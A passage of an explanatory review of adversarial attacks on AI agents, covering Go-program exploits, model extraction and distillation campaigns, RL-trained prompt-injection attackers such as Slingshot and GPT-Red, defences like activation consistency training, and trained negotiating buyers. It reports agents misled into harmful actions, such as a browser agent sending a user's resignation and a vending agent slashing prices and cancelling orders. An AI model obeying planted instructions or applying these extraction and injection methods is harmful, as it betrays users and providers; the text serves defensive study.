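The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger series, which the researchers left out because it would have required changes to their software. The KataGo training site lists further releases up to April 2026, when the project added a considerably larger network. The site's ratings are based on about two million games, all between KataGo networks, which according to the site may inflate the ratings slightly. Such games would be unlikely to reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

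KataGo has also started to move away from purely convolutional designs. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, describe experimental support for training transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has since released transformer networks that are stronger and misread complicated fights less often. The ResTNet results offer some hope that these networks also handle rings better, but the 78% win rate against the earlier transformer is a reason for caution.

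Nobody appears to have published a test of an adversary trained against any KataGo network released after May 2024, so it is unclear how exploitable the current networks are. The later evidence is anecdotal. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat top Go programs by pretending to play terribly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He did not say which versions of these programs this works against.

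## Copying an agent from its observable behaviour

Wang and colleagues could practise against KataGo as much as they liked because anyone can download it. Companies usually keep the weights of their commercial agents private, so an opponent who wants unlimited practice has to build a substitute. Model extraction means building a working copy of a model, or recovering part of it, from its answers to queries.

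An opponent with a copy of the agent can practise against it as often as its computers allow, without paying fees, hitting usage limits or alerting the victim's owner. It can also put the copy in any situation and see how it responds. That comes close to gray-box access, even if the owner offered only black-box access. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, called extraction a "stepping stone to evasion". For example, a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can privately test which messages would get past the original. All of this depends on how closely the copy behaves like the original.

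### Three kinds of copying

People use words such as "extraction" and "stealing" for three different activities:

- Parameter recovery means working out a model's actual weights, or some of them.
- Distillation means training a second model to give the same answers as the first. The two models may have completely different weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.
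- Policy imitation means training a policy to choose the same actions as an agent in one setting, such as a single game.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. An accurate copy does a task as well as the original, while a faithful copy gives the same outputs, including the same mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a company that wants to sell a rival product, but an adversary needs fidelity because it exploits the original's mistakes. A copy of KataGo that played equally well but judged rings correctly would not help an adversary find the cyclic attack.

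### Recovering a model's parameters

Tramèr and colleagues tested the machine-learning services of Amazon and BigML by training models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's, then trying to reconstruct those models from their outputs. With 650 to 4,013 queries, they built copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The slowest attack took 35 minutes. BigML's prices started at between $0.10 and $5 per thousand queries, so 4,013 queries would have cost between about $0.40 and $20.

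The targets were simple models with few unknown parameters, and the services returned precise confidence scores that revealed a lot about those parameters. When the researchers used only the final labels, their copies of several kinds of model still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but this took up to 100 times as many queries.

Language models are far larger. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. A language model ends with a layer that turns an internal summary of the text into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

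$$f(p) = \text{softmax}(W\, g(p))$$

Here $g(p)$ is the summary of input $p$, $W$ holds the last layer's weights, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The summary is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA 65B, an openly published model, the summary has 8,192 numbers, while there are 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The scores therefore cannot vary freely, and their pattern reveals the summary's length and, up to a mathematical ambiguity, the weights in $W$.

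Recovering the layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and took tens of millions of very short queries. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the length of the summary, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

This was the first time anyone had recovered exact information about the weights of a deployed language model, but it covered only a small fraction of them. In LLaMA 65B, for example, the last layer holds about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer, and earlier methods that recover entire networks work only on small, simple ones. An opponent looking for a practice partner would therefore do better with distillation or policy imitation, which don't require the original weights.

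### Imitating an agent's actions

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, copied agents that had learned by reinforcement. Their adversary could run the agent in its normal environment and record each situation and action. It did not know the agent's weights or training method, or how confident the agent was in each choice. The researchers judged the copy by two standards:

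$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i^*)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i)\Big]\right|\le\delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[d(a^*,a)\big]\le\xi$$

Here $a^*$ denotes the victim's actions, $a$ the copy's actions, $r$ the reward and $d$ the distance between the two patterns of action. The first condition, accuracy, requires the copy to earn nearly the same total reward as the victim. The second, fidelity, requires the copy to act in nearly the same way.

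Chen and colleagues' method first guessed which family of training algorithms had produced the victim, then trained an imitator of that type. They report up to 100% accuracy and 97% fidelity, and found that attacks developed using a copy succeeded against the original significantly more often. Bui and colleagues later used similar imitation when training an adversary.

These victims were much simpler than a language-model agent, which can write any text and use many tools.

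### Distillation from commercial models in 2026

The largest known attempts to copy frontier models have used distillation. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI sent a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026 accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

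Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described later campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table lists the report's minimum counts of exchanges next to the counts from February.

| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
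| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba since April. Most of the 151 million must therefore have come later or been missing from the earlier count.

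These figures are allegations by Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. Anthropic says it identified the firms from IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to individual researchers. But the counts come from its private records, so outsiders cannot check them.

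US government agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. At least one detail is doubtful. The advisory says DeepSeek carried out the distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

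Tian Feng, a Chinese expert, rejected the accusations against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. He said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. Tian formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic had not yet accused. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment before publication.

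The best evidence from outside the dispute is Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese models. The article documents the practice but does not confirm Anthropic's counts or its claims of fraud. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal.

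It is still uncertain how much the practice has helped Chinese companies. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the September disclosures did not measure distillation's role across the Chinese industry.

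The United States has mostly responded with warnings and technical advice. The House report recommends penalizing illicit extraction, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

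The campaigns show that a determined organisation can collect more than a hundred million answers from a commercial model, but not that the resulting copies would be useful for practising against Claude. The accused companies apparently wanted products with similar abilities, which requires accuracy more than fidelity. Anthropic does not report that any of them used a copy to develop attacks on Claude, and it does not measure how many of Claude's mistakes the copies share. It says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to distilled models, so a copy may differ from Claude in some of the behaviour that matters most to an attacker.

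### How faithful a copy must be

In an early experiment, Behzadan and Hsu (*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, 2019) measured how the quality of a copy affects an attack. They trained agents with three standard methods (DQN, A2C and PPO2) on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and copied each agent from 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observed steps. They then looked for small changes to the copy's observations that altered its action, and made the same changes to the original's observations. The table shows how often, on average, the original's action also changed in a 500-step episode.

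| Steps observed | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

The attack generally transferred better with more observations, but the number needed varied widely. Five times as many observations produced about 50 times as many successes against the DQN victim, while going from 2,500 to 5,000 observations made little difference against the A2C victim.

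In another test, the adversary used the copy only to decide when to interfere, and the researchers assumed that each interference would make the victim take the action the adversary wanted. A rough copy was then almost as useful as a good one. With copies built from 1,000 steps, the victims' scores fell 478 to 487 points short of the maximum, compared with about 490 points for copies built from 5,000 steps. How accurate a copy must be therefore depends on how the adversary uses it. Both tests let the adversary alter the victim's observations directly, so neither involved a counter-policy.

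A copy with high average agreement may still diverge from the victim in a long encounter. Suppose a copy chooses the same action as the victim 97% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it matches the victim throughout 20 decisions is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. For 100 decisions, it is about 5%. An attack that relies on an exact sequence of 100 replies would therefore usually fail, although an adversary that adjusts to the victim's actual replies might still succeed.

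Average agreement can also hide differences in rare situations. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured agreement both on typical inputs and on inputs drawn evenly from everything the model could receive. Rare situations matter because a counter-policy often leads its victim into them. Large rings of stones are rare in ordinary Go games, for example, so a copy of KataGo could judge all of them correctly, unlike the original, and still agree with it almost everywhere else.

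However, a model can share a weakness without being a close copy. The cyclic attack sometimes beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, neither of which was trained to imitate KataGo. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that attacks transfer better between language models that represent text in similar ways, and that distilling a model's answers to harmless questions can increase this transfer. A copy may therefore share weaknesses that it was not deliberately trained to reproduce.

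No published study appears to have measured how closely a copy must match a frontier agent before a counter-policy trained against the copy works on the original. The answer would probably vary with the task, and would also depend on the agent's private instructions, tools and safeguards, which a copy of the underlying model would lack.

### Defences and their costs

Limiting the number of queries is the simplest defence, but an attacker can spread its queries over many accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 860 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also inconvenience such customers. Carlini and colleagues note that tracking queries across accounts would require a shared record of every customer's activity, which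 creates privacy risks.

Providers can also look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic watches for large numbers of repetitive requests that target a few valuable abilities, and for accounts that share payment methods or act in unison. It may block the requests, ban the accounts or ask users to verify their identity. A business that processes thousands of similar documents might also look suspicious, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag innocent customers. Carlini and colleagues say attackers can often defeat this kind of detection.

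The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer flagged by mistake could then receive worse answers without knowing why. The agencies report that distillers already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such measures.

Copying is harder to detect when a company buys existing conversations, because the original requests came from ordinary users. Martindale considers such purchases harder to stop than direct queries.

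Another option is to reveal less. The attack by Carlini and colleagues relied on features that let customers see and adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. OpenAI and Google restricted those features after the attack was disclosed, but developers had also used them for legitimate purposes, such as controlling the form of a model's answers. Adding noise to the probabilities would also protect the model, but could make them less useful.

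Many distillers want a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Anthropic now provides a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version. It also prevents new API customers from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to that reasoning. These measures leave honest users with less information for checking an answer and developers with less freedom to edit a conversation. They also do little to prevent policy imitation, because an agent has to act to be useful, and Chen and colleagues needed only an agent's actions to imitate its policy.

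Owners can watermark a model so that they can recognise a stolen copy, usually by training the model to give unusual responses to certain inputs. This may have little effect on ordinary users if they rarely encounter those inputs. However, Chen and colleagues found that their copies could evade watermark checks. Even a durable watermark would not stop someone from practising against a copy in private, because the owner would never get to test that copy.

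Behzadan and Hsu suggest having the agent choose randomly among actions that are nearly as good as the best one, to make it less predictable. They did not test the idea, and they warn that too much randomness would harm performance. An opponent could still learn the probability of each action, but would probably need more observations.

Some evidence suggests that the defences have slowed distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Anthropic says that Z.AI gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but then turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. When Anthropic banned a group of accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the company quickly moved to another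 group.

Most of these defences protect the service through which customers query a model, so they offer less protection when an opponent deals with the deployed agent directly. A retailer could record how shopping agents respond to its prices without sending any queries to the model's developer. It might also need far fewer examples than a company trying to copy all of a model's abilities, because it would only have to imitate the agent's behaviour in its own shop. It is unknown how well this would work against a current commercial agent.

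## Attackers trained to misdirect language-model agents

An opponent who can query a language-model agent freely, or who has a good enough copy of it, can learn by trial and error what defeats it while the agent stays fixed, as Gleave and colleagues' adversaries did against the simulated robots. In several recent studies the adversary is itself a language model, which sends the agent messages and succeeds if the agent does something that its user or developer would not have allowed.

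### How far the likeness to a game goes

*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes such an attack as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form of a one-player problem in reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a message one token at a time. At each step its situation consists of its goal, the user's task and the tokens it has written so far, and its action is the next token. Once the message is complete, the researchers place it where the victim will read it, run the victim, and reward the attacker according to the outcome. For a goal $g$ and a task context $c$, the attacker's training looks for the policy that achieves

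$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid g,\, c)}\big[R(r^{\text{sec}}, r^{\text{util}})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the finished message, $r^{\text{sec}}$ indicates whether the victim carried out the attacker's instruction, and $r^{\text{util}}$ indicates whether it also completed the user's task. The formula has no separate term for the victim because a fixed victim is part of the attacker's environment. *PISmith* (2026) uses the same idea to train an "attack policy" for one model and its defence.

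Some exploitability theory still applies, since a trained attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. The benchmark is simpler than in most games, because an agent that never obeyed a stranger's instructions would keep every attacker's success rate at zero. An agent could also do this by refusing every task, so a useful test has to check that it still finishes the user's work.

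Prompt injection differs from the attack on KataGo because the attacker wins by getting the agent to obey text planted in a web page, rather than by beating it under rules that apply to both sides. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classifies the technique as social engineering, like a phishing email.

These results are harder to interpret than those from Go because no fixed rules define which text an attacker may write or where. Researchers set their own limits, and the success rate depends on them. The test for a non-transitive cycle, which checks whether an amateur can beat the attacker, also has no obvious counterpart here, because the attacker never attempts the victim's job. The two sides' interests are not strictly opposed either, since an agent can book the right flight for its user and still send the user's passport number to a stranger.

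### An attacker trained against a single agent

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot. It acts only as a participant in a conversation, which makes it closer to a game-playing adversary than most such attackers. The victim, an agent built on the openly published model Qwen2.5-32B, could use tools in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging accounts, which contained no planted text. Slingshot, a smaller model with no tools of its own, received the agent's replies and shortened tool outputs.

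Slingshot had to get the agent to use its tools for something it would normally refuse to do, such as giving away a customer's identity details. The software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, so nobody had to judge how harmful an answer was.

The researchers tested Slingshot on 41 tasks that it had not trained on, with 100 attempts at each. Before training, the same model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts when instructed to act as an attacker, and after training it succeeded in 67.0%. On tasks that the attacker solved at least once, the average number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The training took 156 GPU-hours (6.5 GPU-days), while training the cyclic adversary in Go took more than 2,000 GPU-days.

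The baseline is low partly because Nellessen and Kachman kept only tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time and the agent's refusals caused most of the failures. The gap between the baseline and the 67.0% would probably be smaller on a typical task, although this selection does not inflate the 67.0% itself, which comes from hard tasks.

Allowing a longer conversation made little difference. A version of Slingshot limited to a single message peaked at 73.1% on these tasks during training, and a version allowed up to three turns peaked at 77.4%.

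Nellessen and Kachman then tried the single-message version on other models without retraining it. The table compares it with two untrained attackers, one given a plain description of the goal and one given instructions on how to act as an attacker.

| Victim | Untrained, plain description | Untrained, attacker's instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
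| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot succeeded in 56.0% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, compared with 40.7% for an untrained attacker that simply asked for what it wanted. Training against Qwen therefore added about 15 percentage points. Against the last three models in the table, Slingshot did no better than an untrained attacker.

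A model's family was also a poor predictor of its vulnerability to Slingshot. Two other sizes of Qwen2.5 resisted the attack much better than Gemini and DeepSeek did. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that models have the same weaknesses when their safety training shares methods and data. This would explain why some unrelated models are vulnerable to the same attacks, but they did not test it directly.

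They also conclude that an attacker could find a commercial model's blind spots on its own computers, without alerting the provider. Their results show that this sometimes works, but that the attacker could not know beforehand which models it would work on. The rates near zero do not prove that those models are safe, because Slingshot was never trained against them. The cyclic adversary similarly won only a few percent of its games against Go programs that turned out to share KataGo's weakness.

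Meta-SecAlign, which its developers fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, was unexpectedly more vulnerable to Slingshot than the ordinary Llama model it was based on. Slingshot succeeded in 39.2% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign and 11.5% against the ordinary model. Nellessen and Kachman suspect that training against one kind of attack can weaken a model against others. However, they ran Meta-SecAlign without the separate channel for untrusted text that its defence relies on. An untrained attacker with a plain description also succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign and 0.4% against the ordinary model, so Meta-SecAlign may simply have been more likely to follow any request in a conversation.

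### Attackers that learn during the contest

An opponent can also adapt to a particular agent without training a model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used ordinary commercial models as attackers and let them learn from their failed attempts. In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, the defending model has an everyday job, such as reviewing an expense claim or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls one piece of the text the defender reads.

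Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds and ended when the attacker first succeeded. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked each of the three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests.

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds | Distinct successful inputs, best attacker | Distinct successful inputs, all three attackers |
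|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 16 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 24 | 53 |

A test that allowed only one attempt would have found almost no successful attacks. Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, so an attacker given more rounds would presumably have succeeded more often.

The number of attempts alone does not explain this. In a separate comparison on three scenarios, attackers that could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

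Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, so someone testing an agent with only one of them would have missed much of what the group found. But the three also fought three times as many contests, so the result doesn't show whether adding attackers works better than giving the best one more attempts.

The attackers did better when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. On three scenarios, Claude Opus won 57.4% of contests against defenders without this memory and 31.5% against defenders with it. A real attacker can often get the same advantage by opening a new conversation for each attempt, unless the provider links those conversations.

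Many of the successful attacks were specific to the model they had beaten. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests unchanged. The messages worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8% on the other two models. Transfer also depended on direction. Messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while messages that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

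As with the poker programs, ranking the models by average result would be a poor guide to their specific weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Claude Opus to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the task was to recommend whether to accept a scientific paper, they succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and never against Claude Opus. An opponent who knew which model an agent used would therefore know which kind of task to attack.

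Jain and colleagues also tried a simple defence, a paragraph telling the defender which parts of its input to trust when they conflicted. Over six scenarios, it reduced the attackers' successes from 110 to 70 out of 270. Successes fell from 13 to zero in the paper-review scenario but stayed at 18 in the secret-keeping scenario.

The software around a model also made a large difference. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, participants built 20 defences around the same open model, and attackers' success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points across them. An opponent who practises only against the underlying model may therefore badly misjudge the finished product.

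These contests were simpler than real use. The defenders in the main experiment had no tools, and an attack counted as a success if forbidden content or a forbidden decision appeared in the answer, whether or not it would have had any consequences. A broader definition of forbidden output raises the number of successes from 108 to 152.

### OpenAI's loop of attack and retraining

A developer can run the same kind of search against its own product, with better access than any outsider. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas web browser. The agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user.

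OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against its browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revised the draft and tried again, often several times. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outside users, and it hopes this advantage will let its model find weaknesses before outsiders do.

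The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and gave it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The company intends to keep repeating this loop, much as Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds in Go.

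OpenAI published no figure for how far the December update reduced successful attacks, and a spokesperson declined to say whether there had been a measurable reduction, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*. The only public evidence was one example, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, in which the updated agent notices the resignation attack and asks the user how to proceed. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, says that such testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

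Measured reductions for a newer model followed in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker of the same name, which OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for each valid attack that succeeded, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and completing the original task. To keep the attacks realistic, the researchers usually let GPT-Red change only one tool's response or a few unprotected files, and gave it no reward for attacks that broke these limits.

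Wallace and colleagues used a group of defenders because they found that an attacker trained against a single frozen defender became good mainly at beating that defender and did worse against others. With several defenders, the attacker learned to look for each one's weakness. In a trial with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. A developer wants the broad attacker because it produces more varied training material, but the narrow one would be enough for an opponent interested in one product.

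In a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Some of that lead came from being able to test drafts on the victim. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts first.

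OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI system that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practicing in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real system. It got the system to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports these results for that model:

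- It failed one sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best model from four months earlier.
- It failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.
- GPT-Red's success rate in the replica of the 2025 contest, where it could query the victim and revise its attacks, was below 4%.
- On attacks and task types that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

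OpenAI has published a measured reduction for GPT-5.6, but not for the Atlas update. The measured size of the remaining weakness depends heavily on the test. The 0.05% figure probably understates it, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. The last result probably overstates the weakness in ordinary use, because the test includes the attacks that had worked best on earlier models, and scoring errors sometimes kept any model from a perfect result. The contest figure also leaves out the other safeguards of a finished product.

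GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its weights had not adapted to that model. A harder test would train the attacker further against the finished GPT-5.6. Wang and colleagues did this with the defended KataGo, and the cyclic attack worked again.

Most of the models in these studies are older than those now in use. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) in October. Their results belong with the developers' own evaluations. Success rates against older models such as Claude Haiku 3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash should not be read as estimates for a current agent. Newer models may resist these attackers better, but newer attackers will also be more capable.

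### A defence tested against attackers trained for it

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that defences need testing against attackers who adapt to them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested two related defences against such attackers in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Both defences teach a model to behave the same way whether or not its input contains an injection.

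The simpler version trains the model to reproduce the answer it would have given to the clean input. The other, activation consistency training, works on the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer. It makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\| h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2\right]$$

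Here $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the original input and $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ is the same input with the injection. The term $h[\ell,t]$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, where $t$ runs over the last few tokens that both inputs share. The original model, $\theta_0$, stays fixed while the defended model, $\theta$, learns to match it. If the match were perfect at those tokens, the injection would have little effect on the activity from which the model begins its answer.

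Shah and colleagues tested the defences on five openly published reasoning models. They first used standard collections of ready-made attacks, then trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning for each target. Against undefended models, these attackers succeeded nearly every time.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the better defence depended on the kind of attack. Matching the answers looked better against ready-made attacks. In one collection, 4.4% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 29.6% against matching the internal activity. But attackers trained for the target succeeded 57.4% of the time against matching the answers and 37.0% against matching the internal activity. A developer who tested only with ready-made attacks would have chosen the defence that was weaker against trained attackers.

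On Gemma-4-E4B, both defences stopped almost all the ready-made attacks, but neither withstood an attacker trained against that model. On Phi-4-reasoning, matching the answers protected the model better but made it noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks. Activation consistency training worked better on the other models, though it usually made them somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

The models were small, and each attack was a single input to a model without tools. The trained attackers only had to make the model begin its answer with a fixed word. An agent that browses, remembers and spends money has more targets for an attacker, but its developer can also intervene at more points, for example by asking the user to confirm a payment.

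## Opponents trained to out-bargain language-model agents

A seller can profit from knowing a shopping agent's habits without planting any instructions. For example, if the agent tends to meet sellers halfway, the seller can start with a higher price. This is the closest parallel to the attack on KataGo, because in both cases the opponent makes only legal moves and wins by predicting the victim's responses.

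Bargaining also has a clear score when researchers set both sides' limits themselves. If the buyer can pay at most $B$ and the item costs the seller $C$, a price of $P$ gives the buyer this share of the available gain:

$$\frac{B-P}{B-C}$$

If a bottle of cologne costs the seller $23.24 and the buyer has a budget of $56, a price of $30 gives the buyer about 79% of the gain from the sale. At $56, the buyer gets none of it.

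### A buyer trained against a fixed seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this share as the reward for training a buyer. The buyer and the seller both started as Qwen3-30B, and the seller stayed fixed while the buyer trained. The software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from a seller that mistakenly agreed to a loss. Each negotiation concerned a real Amazon product and lasted up to six rounds. The buyer scored zero if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

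The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers, which for a while were so low that the seller often walked away. It then made more moderate offers, and finally lowered its openings again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. In the cologne negotiation, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon agreed to pay its whole $56 budget. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

The table gives average scores on products not used in training. Failed negotiations count as zero. The researchers created the begging, insulting and stubborn sellers by giving the practice seller an extra instruction to behave that way.

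| Buyer | Practice seller | Begging | Insulting | Stubborn | GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

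The trained buyer scored almost twice as much as GPT-5.4 against the practice seller, and more than twice as much as two models over 20 times its size. None of the larger models had practised against this seller, so the comparison shows the benefit of practice but is weak evidence about the effect of size.

The trained buyer also did best against all three hostile sellers. However, when the seller it had studied at length was told to refuse almost every offer, the buyer's score fell from 0.77 to 0.12. Such a stubborn seller would presumably also lose many sales.

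### Skill or exploitation

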